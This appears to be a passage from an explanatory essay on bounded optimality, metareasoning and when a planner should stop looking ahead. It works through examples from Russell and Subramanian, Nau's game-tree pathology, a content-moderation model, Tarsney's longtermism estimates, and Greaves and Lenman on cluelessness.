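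A designer can find such a sequence without trying every possible one. Russell and Subramanian's general method takes a number of steps proportional to the procedures' total running time multiplied by the square of the number of procedures. For the 40 networks, that is about 1.3 million steps, which the designer needs to carry out only once.

### A weaker standard

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a slightly faster processor can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor $k$, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. In the version they mostly use, this must hold for the worst case at every level of complexity above some threshold. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they call two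 sorting methods equally efficient even though one always takes twice as long.

This allowance lets us build a program without knowing how delay will reduce the value of an answer. The program uses the doubling contracts described earlier, starting with a deadline of one second and running the best procedure for each deadline. With the three procedures, it runs nothing at first, then the first procedure twice, then the third. On a machine four times faster, it has an answer worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, and it is never behind the best program on the original machine. On the original machine with an unknown deadline, the program would be worth only 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best program.

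The universal program also can't always determine when to stop. It can if a signal announces the deadline, but if delay does steady harm, Russell and Subramanian have to supply it with an aspiration level, which they calculate from the rate of harm. The weaker standard makes the choice of program depend less on the machine, but the stopping point still depends on how much harm delay does.

### What the designer has to supply

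Bounded optimality ends the regress by taking the machine, the situations the designer expects, and the utility function as given. Changing any of them can change the result. In the example with the three procedures, if the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first twenty seconds instead of the first ten, the third procedure alone is worth 0.455 and the second 0.375, so the designer should no longer choose the second. A machine twice as fast would have the same effect.

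People seldom disagree about the machine, and records can often settle which cases to expect. Suppose a designer must choose between two advisory programs for an ambulance service. The fast one is worth 8 units in an emergency and 5 in a routine case, and the thorough one is worth 2 and 6. The fast program is better if more than one case in seven is an emergency. A designer who expects 10% emergencies will therefore choose the thorough program, and one who expects 20% will choose the fast one, but they can check their estimates by counting the emergencies among last year's calls.

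Russell and Subramanian also prove that an agent can learn its procedures from experience with little loss in quality. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best of its kind and each quality estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, the resulting program is very likely to be within 0.04 of the best. They assume that future cases resemble past ones and that someone can score every outcome.

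The best program depends heavily on how the designer describes the situations the agent is expected to face. If the designer expected only one situation and knew all about it, the best program would produce the right action without any thinking. The agent needs to deliberate only because the designer can't say in advance which situation will arise. On a question that nobody has faced before, such as how to treat a new kind of mind, the designer has no records for estimating how likely each situation is. The probabilities the designer chooses may then determine how long the agent thinks.

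The utility function is the hardest to settle. Russell and Subramanian treat it as external to the agent and part of the problem that the designer has to solve. In their mail sorter, they assigned a utility of 1 to a correctly sorted letter and 0 to a misread one. Records can't determine how a rescue service should weigh pain against the risk of death, so two services with the same machine, calls and records could weigh them differently and end up with different programs.

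Horvitz's page *Bounded optimality* notes that different constraints on a system define different classes of bounded optimality. So calling an agent bounded-optimal is informative only if the designer also specifies which machine, situations and values are meant.

### Is the best program harder to find than the best action?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has objected to theories of this kind on the grounds that optimising under constraints can demand more knowledge and computation than ordinary optimising, which ignores the cost of thinking. Besides looking for the best action, an agent that allows for this cost has to know the likely benefit and cost of every way of looking for that action.

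Results from computer science support the objection. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities before 5 a.m. and can save money by spending more computing time on any of them. With five hours of computing it saves at most 2.5, for example by giving three hours to the first city and two to the second. With six hours it can save 4 by giving all six to the third, so one extra hour changes the whole allocation. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the best allocation is NP-complete in general, even when the company can predict exactly how much each hour will save.

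They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide which option to examine first when an agent must choose among several in limited time. In their example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, or not dig, and has time to test at most two sites. Its best policy is to test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't, so even in this small problem it must plan for both results. The general problem stays NP-hard even when the agent can examine each option only once and each option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

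These results, like Stenseke's, concern exact answers in the worst case. Dean and Boddy's method still works when returns diminish. A designer can also make progress without knowing the best possible score, by testing two programs on the same thousand past calls to see which does better. The methods described earlier improved on simple rules in this way.

This reply doesn't remove the regress for the designer, who must still decide when to stop testing programs. A designer who tests a few dozen and keeps the best has found only the best of those few dozen, and bounded optimality doesn't supply a reason to stop there. This is Simon's satisficing, applied to programs instead of actions. The designer can still justify stopping if the last several attempts added little compared with the effort of another attempt. The regress then ends in a rough estimate based on experience, which others can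 check against the records of the tests.

### Comparing plans of different sizes

The philosopher John Pollock raises a different objection in *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*. He argues that an agent should choose actions by choosing plans that contain them. He thinks plans should be evaluated by expected value, but that the agent can't simply compare plans by their expected values, and that a realistic agent can't aim to find the optimal plan.

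One plan can score higher than another just because it covers more, and almost any plan can be extended, so a higher score is not always a reason to choose a plan. Suppose evacuating a valley by bus is worth 10 units, evacuating it by boat is worth 9, and repairing a hospital roof elsewhere is worth 3. The plan "evacuate by boat and repair the roof" is worth 12, more than "evacuate by bus", but the agent should use buses and repair the roof as well, which is worth 13. Instead of comparing separate plans by score, Pollock proposes locally global planning, in which the agent keeps one overall plan and looks for local changes that would improve it.

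Bounded optimality avoids the problem of size because the designer compares programs rather than plans, scoring each program on the whole history it produces over the same environments. A program that evacuated by boat and repaired the roof would score 12 for those events, and one that evacuated by bus and repaired the roof would score 13. Pollock's method could be one of the programs compared. His claim that a realistic agent can't aim for the optimum also fits the approach, since the designer does the optimising, and only approximately.

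But to score a whole history, someone has to decide how long the history is. Russell and Subramanian deal with this by dividing time into episodes. Each episode ends when the agent acts, and the next starts afresh, so the designer can score each decision separately. This suits a letter-sorting machine, because how it handles one envelope doesn't affect the next. The reservoir doesn't start afresh, because the water the operator holds back tonight is still there when the next storm comes. By the earlier figures, designers who score programs the morning after the rain will prefer one that holds the water, while those who wait until after the next storm will prefer one that releases it.

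## Does looking further ahead give a better verdict?

Designers who score the reservoir program the morning after the rain will choose a different program from designers who wait for the next storm. The second group has seen more of what happened, but its choice may still be worse. Methods for deciding when to stop rely on the idea that more evaluation tends to improve the choice. Leaving aside the time it takes, a computation can't be expected to make the choice worse, provided the agent's estimates correctly average over everything it believes. An evaluation with a horizon often breaks that condition, because it adds up the consequences as far as the horizon and counts everything beyond as zero, even if the agent could make a fair guess at what comes next.

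### No checkmate in life

Daniel Dennett (1986), in *The Moral First Aid Manual*, compares the problem of how far to look ahead with the one facing designers of chess programs. A program that stops looking ahead just after capturing a piece may miss that the capture was bait. Designers reduce this error with a principle of quiescence, which makes the program look a few moves beyond any flurry of exchanges, until the board is quiet. Chess games also end, so a program can work backwards from a checkmate to find out what the earlier positions were worth.

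Dennett argues that "there is no checkmate in life" and no quiet point that deserves the same trust. His example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Suppose a planner finds that some policy would lead to such an accident with probability $p$. To calculate the policy's expected value, the planner must put a number on how good or bad the accident would be. The number might be strongly negative, since the accident frightened the public and wrecked a reactor. It might be positive if the fright made other plants safer and prevented something worse, or negative again if it kept coal plants running. Speaking after seven quiet years, Dennett thought that nobody could yet tell, and that no particular later date was sure to settle the question. He concludes that the morally relevant effects of our actions are "bound to be incalculable unless we place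 arbitrary limits on them".

A consequentialist has two partial answers. First, the planner only needs the difference between the options, so an accident that is equally likely under every option doesn't affect the choice. Second, a planner who thinks the accident is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100 can give it an expected value of zero. But the second answer requires a reason to think the odds are even, and Dennett's planner may not have one.

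The word "arbitrary" is easier to dispute. A limit isn't arbitrary if the planner can show that looking past it would probably not change the choice enough to justify the effort. Designers of chess programs can come close to showing this because they know what an unfinished exchange looks like. The easiest way to see whether a moral planner can do the same is to consider one that knows everything except how far to look.

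### A verdict that changes at the seventh step

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) construct such a case from content moderation. An online network has five users: two extremists, two moderates and a connector. The connector is in contact with everyone, and each of the others is in contact only with the connector and the other member of their own pair. Each user has a polarisation score, which starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. At every step, each user's score becomes 0.9 times a weighted average of their own score and their contacts' scores.

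The platform can sanction users once, at the start. A sanction cuts a user's score to 0.2 and their weight in everyone's average to a tenth. It also makes them resentful, and the resentment adds to their score at every later step, fading by 5% each time. Welfare falls as users become more polarised and as contacts disagree more. Each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before.

The choice is whether to sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. Kanwal and colleagues give the totals for depths 2 and 10 and for an unlimited horizon. The totals in the rows between can be calculated from the parameters in their appendix.

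| Depth | Extremists only | Extremists and connector | Lead of the broader sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 | 0.21 |
| 3 | −0.372 | −0.177 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.428 | −0.274 | 0.15 |
| 5 | −0.470 | −0.371 | 0.10 |
| 6 | −0.504 | −0.460 | 0.04 |
| 7 | −0.531 | −0.539 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 | −0.13 |
| unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 | −0.32 |

(Depth 2 covers the moment of the sanction and one step after it. The paper's formula would include one step more, but its printed totals fit this count.)

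A planner that stops at depth 2 sanctions the connector too and ends up about 0.32 worse off than it could have been. Kanwal and colleagues explain the reversal by resentment spreading slowly from the connector through the whole network. Their parameters suggest instead that the loss comes mainly from the extremists, whose scores climb to 0.58 by depth 6, compared with 0.33 under the narrower sanction. The connector used to calm them but, once sanctioned, has too little influence to do so. The moderates' scores stay below 0.04 for the first six steps, much lower than if the platform had left the connector alone.

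### What a one-step check misses

If the planner at depth 2 looks one step further, the broader sanction still leads, by 0.20 instead of 0.21. The extra step doesn't change the choice, so it has no value, and a rule that values one step at a time stops at depth 2, however little computation the next step takes. The single-step assumption fails again, but here the dispatcher's remedy of considering two steps together isn't enough. The verdict stays the same at depths 3 to 6, so even a planner that required four unchanged verdicts before stopping would choose wrongly.

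The planner's own totals also understate the benefit of looking further ahead. At depth 7, they favour the narrower sanction by only 0.008, but switching to it is worth 0.32 over the whole future. If the planner used the smaller figure to value its extra five steps, it would hardly ever judge them worth taking.

The lead gives more warning of a reversal than the verdict does. It falls by 0.04 between depths 3 and 4, leaving 0.15, so a planner that extended this trend would expect a reversal in about four more steps. At depth 3 the same method would have placed the reversal much too far ahead, because the lead had fallen by little more than 0.01.

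The planner could also roughly estimate the value of what happens beyond its horizon, as a chess program does when it scores the last position it reaches. If it assumes that welfare stays for ever at the level of the last step it examined, it chooses the narrower sanction from depth 4 onwards, three steps earlier than without the estimate. At depth 2, however, the same assumption raises the broader sanction's lead from 0.21 to 1.36, so a careless guess about the future can make a planner more confident in a mistake.

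This model has something like Dennett's quiet point. At depth 2 the resentment is still at 95% of its original level, and it takes about 14 steps to halve. A planner that treated resentment as chess programs treat an unfinished exchange would know that it had stopped while the resentment was still fading. But it has to know that resentment matters and how slowly it fades. If resentment halved at every step, the broader sanction would stay ahead at every depth and stopping at depth 2 would be right. The totals at depth 2 are the same in both cases, because the fading hasn't yet affected anyone's score, so the planner couldn't tell from the calculation up to that point which case it was in.

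This toy network proves that a verdict can stay the same over several steps of lookahead and still be wrong, even for a planner with a perfect model and no doubts about its values. The reversal results from the network's parameters, and one example doesn't show how often real moderation decisions reverse like this.

### Modelling more people or looking further

Kanwal and colleagues connect depth with a second choice, which is how finely to represent the people affected. They define the breadth $b$ of a model as the number of parties it distinguishes plus the number of links between them. The network above has five users and six links, so its breadth is 11. In their simplified cost model, looking $H$ steps ahead costs

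$$\text{Cost}(b,H) = \alpha b + \beta b H^p,$$

where $\alpha$ is the cost of describing each party or link, $\beta$ is the cost of tracing it forward, and $p \ge 1$ determines how fast that cost rises with depth. If the planner has a fixed budget and most of it goes on tracing, the greatest affordable depth shrinks in proportion to $b^{-1/p}$. Doubling the breadth halves the depth when $p=1$ and reduces it by about 30% when $p=2$.

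Take the simplest version, in which the cost is just breadth times depth, and give the planner 55 units. It could model the five users in one of three ways. (The breadths here count only the links between groups.)

| Model | Breadth | Affordable depth | Choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate users | 11 | 5 | extremists and connector | 0.32 |
| Extremists, connector, moderates | 5 | 11 | extremists only | 0 |
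| Extremists with connector, moderates | 3 | 18 | extremists and connector | 0.32 |

The most detailed model runs out of computing budget two steps before the verdict changes. The coarsest model looks furthest ahead but must treat everyone in a group alike, so it can't sanction the extremists without also sanctioning the connector, however deep it searches. The middle model succeeds because the two extremists have identical positions in the network, as do the two moderates, so merging each pair loses no information. Real people are seldom interchangeable, and a planner that merges them to save computation may hide the one difference the decision depends on.

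This helps explain why people who share the same values can disagree. Two moderators with the same welfare function would recommend different sanctions if one modelled every user and the other modelled groups. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that some lasting moral disagreements may arise this way.

Kanwal and colleagues don't specify when to stop, though. They fix the budget $B$ and ask how best to use it, so the choice of 55 units already determines where the planner stops. With 77 units, the detailed model would have reached depth 7 and chosen correctly. Rational metareasoning could in principle set the budget, by raising it until the next unit would reduce the expected loss by less than that unit's cost. But Kanwal and colleagues measure the loss against a planner with unlimited resources, a comparison that a limited planner can't make. The simplified cost also leaves out the number of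 possible plans, which can grow exponentially with depth. This doesn't matter in the moderation example, because the platform acts only once.

### When deeper search makes the choice worse

In the moderation example the planner traces each step without error, so looking further than depth 7 never hurts. If the planner makes mistakes, looking further may lead to more of them. In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that searching deeper makes a program's decisions worse in some two-player games, an effect researchers call pathology.

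Nau considered games in which every position offers $m+n$ moves. Where the choice matters, $m$ of them are right and $n$ are wrong. The program searches to depth $d$, scores the positions there with an evaluation function, and passes the scores back by assuming that each player picks the best move. Its scoring errors are independent of each other and equally likely everywhere. For almost every evaluation function, and for all but finitely many combinations of $m$ and $n$, the probability of choosing correctly tends to

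$$\lim_{d \to \infty} D_{m,n}(d) = \frac{m}{m+n},$$

which is the probability of choosing correctly by picking a move at random. The result holds only as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game.

A small example shows how looking further ahead can make a program's choices worse. Suppose there is one right move and one wrong one, and the program correctly labels a position as winning or losing 90% of the time, tossing a coin when the two moves look equal. If it looks one move ahead, it chooses correctly 90% of the time. If it looks two moves ahead, it labels the positions after the opponent's replies instead. After the right move, both replies leave the program winning, but it recognises this only if it labels both correctly, which has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, down from 0.90. After the wrong move, one reply leaves it winning and the other losing, and it mistakes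 the move for a good one with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, barely better than 0.10. It now chooses correctly 86% of the time, falling to 83% at depth three and 67% at depth six. Accuracy falls because the program assumes the opponent always finds the best reply, so one mislabelled position can give the whole branch a wrong score.

This result might depend on the assumption that errors are equally likely everywhere, since forecasts usually get better near the end. Nau (1982) tested this in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, using a game devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The players take turns cutting a board of randomly placed ones and zeros in half and throwing one half away, and the last square decides the winner. The evaluation function counts the remaining ones and becomes much more accurate as the game goes on. Nau compared this with an "incremental"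 game that has the same moves and evaluation function, but in which the strength of a position changes a little with each move, so neighbouring positions resemble each other. The table shows how often a program chose correctly 14 moves from the end. Nau calculated the figures for Pearl's game and estimated the others from 3,200 simulated games.

| Moves looked ahead | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
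|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 6 | 57.0% | 94.6% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program that looks 12 moves ahead does no better than chance, while one that looks 13 moves ahead is always right because it can see how the game ends. Nau suspects that chess and checkers escape pathology partly because they resemble the incremental game. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found pathology strongest where there are many options at each step, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function distinguishes only a few grades. According to the same summary, they also found it in some parts of chess, though it was not widespread in real games. Wilson, Parker and Nau argue in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that games where looking further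 ahead usually helps probably also contain parts where it hurts.

*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) reports a result that bears on Dennett's remark about checkmate. Abramson ran the same program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made the program play worse when the function detected a win only at the last move, but not when it detected wins at various points along the way. Life has no final checkmate, but some results, such as a death, stay fixed. An evaluation that registers these wherever they occur can work back from them, although a death may still have further consequences that nobody has counted.

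How far this applies to moral decisions depends on whether there is an opponent. The dispatcher and the reservoir operator face traffic and weather rather than an opponent who picks the worst reply for them. They average over possible outcomes, and independent errors partly cancel in an average. So Nau's theorem gives them no direct reason to distrust looking further ahead.

An agent that plans ahead assumes it will pick the best of its future options, but the option that looks best is often one it has overrated. Suppose ten follow-up plans are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 units. On average, the best-looking plan will seem about 7.7 units better than it is. With a hundred plans, the overestimate is about 12.5 units. An action that leaves many plans open will therefore look better than an equally good action that leaves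 only one, and looking further ahead makes this worse by adding more plans to choose from.

In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko offer a similar explanation for pathology in a setting with no opponent. Their program found routes on maps from a commercial computer game, looking between 1 and 10 moves ahead. In over 90% of 1,000 problems, at least one increase in depth led to a longer route. This is less severe than it sounds, because each problem had nine chances to show such an increase and most showed only two or three. The pathology arose partly because the program replanned only after completing the moves it had looked at, so it revised its route less often when it searched deeper. When it replanned after every move, the share of problems affected fell to about 40%. Similarly, a flood committee that looks ten years ahead and meets once a decade may do worse than one that looks two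 years ahead and meets every other year.

### What a stopping rule has to know

A stopping rule needs estimates of how likely the verdict is to change, how much that change would be worth, and how many steps it would take to find out. In the moderation example, suppose the planner at depth 2 assigns probability $q$ to resentment fading slowly and $1-q$ to it halving at every step. Five more steps would let it choose correctly in either case, for an expected gain of $0.32q$. Looking further is worth it if the penalty per step is less than $0.064q$, which is 0.032 when $q = 0.5$ and 0.0064 when $q = 0.1$. The estimate of $q$ has to come from knowledge about how long resentment lasts, or from earlier cases, because the planner can't get it from its evaluation so far.

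A platform could collect this by recording what each depth would have recommended in its past cases and then checking what happened to the users. Comparing shallow verdicts with deeper ones is easier, but it assumes the deeper ones are right. In Pearl's game, a program's 12-move verdicts are no more reliable than a coin toss when it is 14 moves from the end, so they would be a poor standard. Outcomes are a better check where someone can observe them in time. A platform might be able to do so within a year, but Dennett's planner was still waiting after seven years.

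Sometimes the planner can do without such records, if it can put a ceiling on what the remaining steps could add. In the moderation example the welfare of the two options never differs by more than 0.15 in a single step. Since each step counts nine-tenths as much as the last, everything after depth $H$ can change the lead by at most

$$0.15 \times \frac{0.9^H}{1-0.9} = 1.5 \times 0.9^H.$$

At depth 2 this bound is 1.2, far more than the lead of 0.21, so the planner can't yet be sure of its verdict. At depth 10 the verdict is correct, but the bound is still 0.52 against a lead of 0.13. By depth 22 at the latest, the lead exceeds the bound and the planner can stop with certainty, though it has looked about three times as far as it needed to for a correct verdict.

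The guarantee depends on the discount and on the ceiling of 0.15. If the possible difference between the options grew by more than about 11% a step, the discount couldn't offset the growth, and the planner could never safely ignore the steps it hadn't examined.

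## What happens when distant consequences could outweigh all the others?

The guarantee in the moderation example depended on later steps counting for less and less. Many consequentialists reject such a discount because they think a person's pain matters equally whenever it occurs. Without the discount, distant consequences could outweigh everything nearby. A dispatcher who chooses between two patients also affects which of them has children, and what those children do. Whether she should spend time on such effects depends on how much she could learn by thinking about them.

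### Growing stakes and shrinking foresight

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of what a later period could add to the dispatcher's lead or take from it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between her forecast for that period and what would really happen, from 0 for a worthless forecast to 1 for a perfect one. If both follow bell curves, working out the forecast revises her lead with a spread of

$$s = \rho\,\sigma.$$

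She can improve her choice only by resolving this part of the uncertainty. $s$ rises from one period to the next if the stakes grow faster than her foresight shrinks, and falls otherwise.

Suppose the stakes quadruple each period and $\rho$ starts at 0.5. The table applies the gain formula from the ambulance case, with a lead of 10 at the start of each period. In the middle columns $\rho$ halves each period, and in the last two it falls to an eighth of its previous value each period.

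| Period | Stakes $\sigma$ | $s$ if $\rho$ halves | Gain | $s$ if $\rho$ falls to an eighth | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.83 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 3.96 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 320 | 40 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 0.00002 |

At 0.5 units a step, the dispatcher whose foresight fades faster examines one period and sends the ambulance. The other dispatcher never stops, because examining each period is worth more than examining the one before. The rates are invented, so the table illustrates both outcomes without showing which to expect in practice.

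A rule under which the dispatcher never stops deliberating is useless because the ambulance never leaves. She can't solve this by deciding in advance how many periods to examine, because a larger number would always have been better. Examining one period would net 0.33 units, two would net 3.8, three 12.2 and four 30, and so on without limit, so there is no best policy. A best policy can exist if the value lost to thinking grows fast enough with each period. If each period takes ten times as much work to trace as the one before, examining the second loses 5 units and gains 3.96, so she stops after the first.

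### An estimate of the race

The philosopher Christian Tarsney works through a similar problem with numbers in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do now. Tarsney compares two ways to spend \$1 million. One is a public health programme that yields 10,000 years of healthy life. The other reduces the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years by two parts in a hundred trillion, a deliberately pessimistic figure.

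In his first model, humanity eventually settles other stars in every direction at a constant speed, so the number of stars it reaches grows roughly with the cube of time. But at a constant rate $r$, events occur that erase the difference the money made. Humanity might die out later anyway, for example, or another civilisation might take its place. The chance that the difference survives to time $t$ is $e^{-rt}$, so the benefit expected at time $t$ is roughly proportional to

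$$t^3 e^{-rt}.$$

The benefit rises until $t = 3/r$ and then falls towards zero, because exponential decay eventually outpaces growth in any fixed power of $t$. If $r$ is one in 10,000 per year, the benefit peaks after 30,000 years, and 99% of it has arrived after about 100,000. The far future therefore has a finite total value even without a discount, and a planner can stop evaluating consequences beyond some point.

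That point depends on $r$, which Tarsney thinks could plausibly be anything from almost one in 100 a year to less than one in $10^{20}$. The total is roughly proportional to $1/r^4$ over part of this range, so a tenfold difference in $r$ can change the total ten-thousandfold. The extinction project beats the health programme if $r$ is below 0.000135 a year, or one such event in about 7,400 years. In his second model, where humanity stays on Earth, the threshold is 0.000000012 a year. That second threshold rises to 0.006 if the money reduces the risk 5,000 times as much and the future holds 100 times as much value each year.

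Nobody can look up the value of $r$, and there is little evidence about how well people predict the distant future. Tarsney cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political and economic forecasts declined towards chance within about five years, though Tarsney notes that they stayed above it. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that reach more than a century ahead. The stopping point in his models fails the third requirement for a non-arbitrary stopping point, because it depends heavily on $r$, whose value nobody can settle.

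Tarsney's figures also measure how much the far future adds to an option's value, which differs from the value of thinking about the far future. An agent might believe the far future matters enormously and still have no computation that would improve its estimate of $r$. Its resolvable spread is then zero, and it should act on the estimate it has.

According to Riley Harris's *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives three reasons in *The Scope of Longtermism* to think that distant effects seldom dominate a decision. The effects of an action may not last, which would keep $\sigma$ small. We may be unable to predict the ones that do last, which would keep $\rho$ small. We may also fail to notice the options that are best in the long run, and so leave them out of the comparison.

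### When the ceiling on thinking disappears

The earlier ceiling on the average number of steps, the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step, holds whatever computations are available, but it requires the value of perfect information to be finite. With a limited number of options, that value is finite if each option has a finite expected value. Distant consequences can break this condition if very large outcomes don't become rare fast enough as their size increases, which statisticians call a heavy tail.

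Suppose the dispatcher's lead is 10 before she counts distant effects. These have a size of 2 units with probability one-half, 4 units with probability one-quarter, and in general $2^n$ units with probability $2^{-n}$. Whatever their size, they are equally likely to favour A or B. Learning the truth would make her switch only if they favoured B by more than 10 units, which needs $n$ to be at least 4. Each such size adds

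$$\tfrac12 \times 2^{-n}\,(2^n - 10) = \tfrac12 - \frac{5}{2^n}$$

to the value of perfect information. This is close to half a unit however large $n$ becomes.

| Largest effect she allows for | Value of perfect information | Ceiling at 0.5 a step |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ (about a thousand) | 2.9 | 6 steps |
| $2^{20}$ (about a million) | 7.9 | 16 steps |
| $2^{100}$ | 47.9 | 96 steps |
| no limit | infinite | none |

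In the last row, she also no longer has a favourite to act on. The possible effects favouring A have an infinite average, and so do those favouring B, so the average difference between them is undefined.

A single enormous but finite outcome can cause a similar problem. Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that distant effects favour A by $10^{15}$ units, and the same chance that they favour B by as much. Perfect information is then worth about 1,000 units and the ceiling is 2,000 steps. If the chance is instead one in ten quadrillion, the ceiling is a fifth of a step, but no dispatcher can tell these two probabilities apart.

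An agent may have no way to learn what it would like to know, so a high upper limit on the value of further thinking is not a reason to think for long. But without such a limit, the agent can't show that it has thought enough unless it examines the computations it hasn't run.

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) describe a gamble devised by the philosopher Bradley Monton that shows how strange such calculations become. You expect to die in 1,000 days. Someone offers to toss a coin until it lands heads, up to 1,000 times, and to extend your life by $2^n$ days if the first heads comes on toss $n$. If all 1,000 tosses land tails, you get $2^{1000}$ days. In exchange, you give up 999 of the days you have left. The expected prize is 1,001 days, so someone who maximises expected days of life accepts, even though this gives them a seven-in-eight chance of living less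 than ten more days.

The value of thinking becomes strange in the same way. In 511 cases out of 512, the prize is worth less than the person gives up to play. Learning the result first would be worth 988 days to someone who would otherwise accept, because they could avoid a large loss. Someone who would refuse the gamble as reckless has far less to gain from learning the result.

### Limiting the values or the probabilities

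One response is to give utility an upper and a lower bound. If the dispatcher counts any distant effect above 1,000 units as 1,000, her lead is 10 again, and the ceiling in the heavy-tailed example is about 7 steps. A bound of a million gives 17 steps and a bound of a billion gives 27, so a thousandfold disagreement about the bound changes the ceiling by only ten steps. In the example with the single enormous outcome, the ceiling is proportional to the bound, so the same disagreement would change it a thousandfold.

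The stopping rule can't supply the bound on value. An agent might have reason to accept some bound, since an infinitely valuable gamble conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that nothing is infinitely better than anything else, but that condition doesn't determine the bound's size. A bound also has a moral drawback. If it is a million units, a disaster that would otherwise count as two million units bad is no worse than one that counts as a million, so someone who could prevent only one of them would have no reason to choose the larger.

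Monton prefers to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, which he calls Nicolausian discounting. In the heavy-tailed example, ignoring effects with a probability below one in a thousand reduces the ceiling to about 4 steps. A threshold of one in a million gives about 14 steps, and one in a billion gives about 24. The agent again has to get the threshold from elsewhere.

Thorstad and Mogensen doubt that anyone can supply the threshold below which a probability may be treated as zero. It can't be as high as one in a thousand, because no rational person treats all such risks as impossible, and presumably nobody knows exactly where it lies. Even someone who did know couldn't tell whether the chance that getting up early changes the distant future is above or below it. They add that Monton's justification for ignoring small probabilities doesn't apply to ordinary choices. He wants to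 avoid options that will very probably make one's only life go badly, and neither getting up early nor sleeping in will do that.

The result of discounting also depends on how the agent describes the possibilities. A flood's probability of one in a thousand is well above a threshold of one in a million. But if the agent divides the flood into 2,000 equally likely water levels and checks them one at a time, each level's probability falls below the threshold and the agent ignores the flood.

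### Effects that nobody can foresee

Both responses assume that the agent has probabilities to work with. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argues that we know almost nothing about most of the consequences of what we do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument. Many important actions affect which people will exist, and many trivial actions help to cause such actions. Bringing one person into existence instead of another has effects that spread very widely and that we cannot know. The consequences we can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean", and they seem a poor basis for judging an action by its outcomes.

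In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves explains how a small act can have distant consequences. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other travellers by a few seconds. If one of them conceives a child that day, the delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, and everything that child goes on to do is a consequence of helping the old lady.

Greaves uses the theory of random walks to show why these effects won't roughly cancel out. If many independent effects are each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number. Suppose the dispatcher's choice has 10,000 such unforeseen effects of one unit each. Their total has a standard deviation of 100, so there is about a 46% chance that it overturns her lead of 10 and sending the ambulance to A turns out worse.

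This doesn't undermine her decision, because she has to go by expected consequences. For every story in which helping A leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which helping B does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and concludes that such unforeseeable effects contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, which leaves the dispatcher's lead at 10.

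The stopping rule is easy to apply here. Perfect information about the 10,000 effects would be worth 35 units, which gives a ceiling of 70 steps, too high to be useful. But none of the steps open to her would reveal which way the effects go, so her foresight $\rho$ is zero. That makes $s$ and the gain zero, and she should stop thinking about the effects at once.

Lenman would object to the claim that the two stories are equally probable because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. This principle can give contradictory answers. If all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, you might divide the possibilities into red and not red, which makes red 50% likely, or into ten colours, which makes red 10% likely.

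Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks that some narrower version must be true. Medical researchers, for instance, rely on something like it when they assume before a trial that no result is specially favoured. She admits that nobody has stated the right restrictions, and relies on the intuition that stories which mirror each other exactly deserve equal probability. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If that is right, the dispatcher loses both her reason to stop and her lead of 10, which assumed that the unforeseen effects average zero.

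Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, replies differently by considering patterns of action instead of single acts, and argues on statistical grounds that we have good reason to expect some patterns to have better consequences. The dispatcher's figures show how this could work. If she chooses the option with the foreseeable lead in 1,000 similar cases, the leads add up to 10,000 units, while independent unforeseen effects have a combined standard deviation of about 3,200. The policy then has about a 99.9% chance of turning out better overall. This assumes that the unforeseen effects don't tend to count against the policy, which someone with a specific worry about it will dispute.

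### Conflicting reasons without probabilities

Greaves thinks such specific worries create a harder problem, which she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when we have some reasons to think that one option would systematically have better unforeseeable effects, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the deaths the nets prevent among young children. But preventing these deaths also affects population size, because the children may later have children of their own and because parents may respond by having fewer. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad, and they don't mirror each other as the stories about the dictator do.

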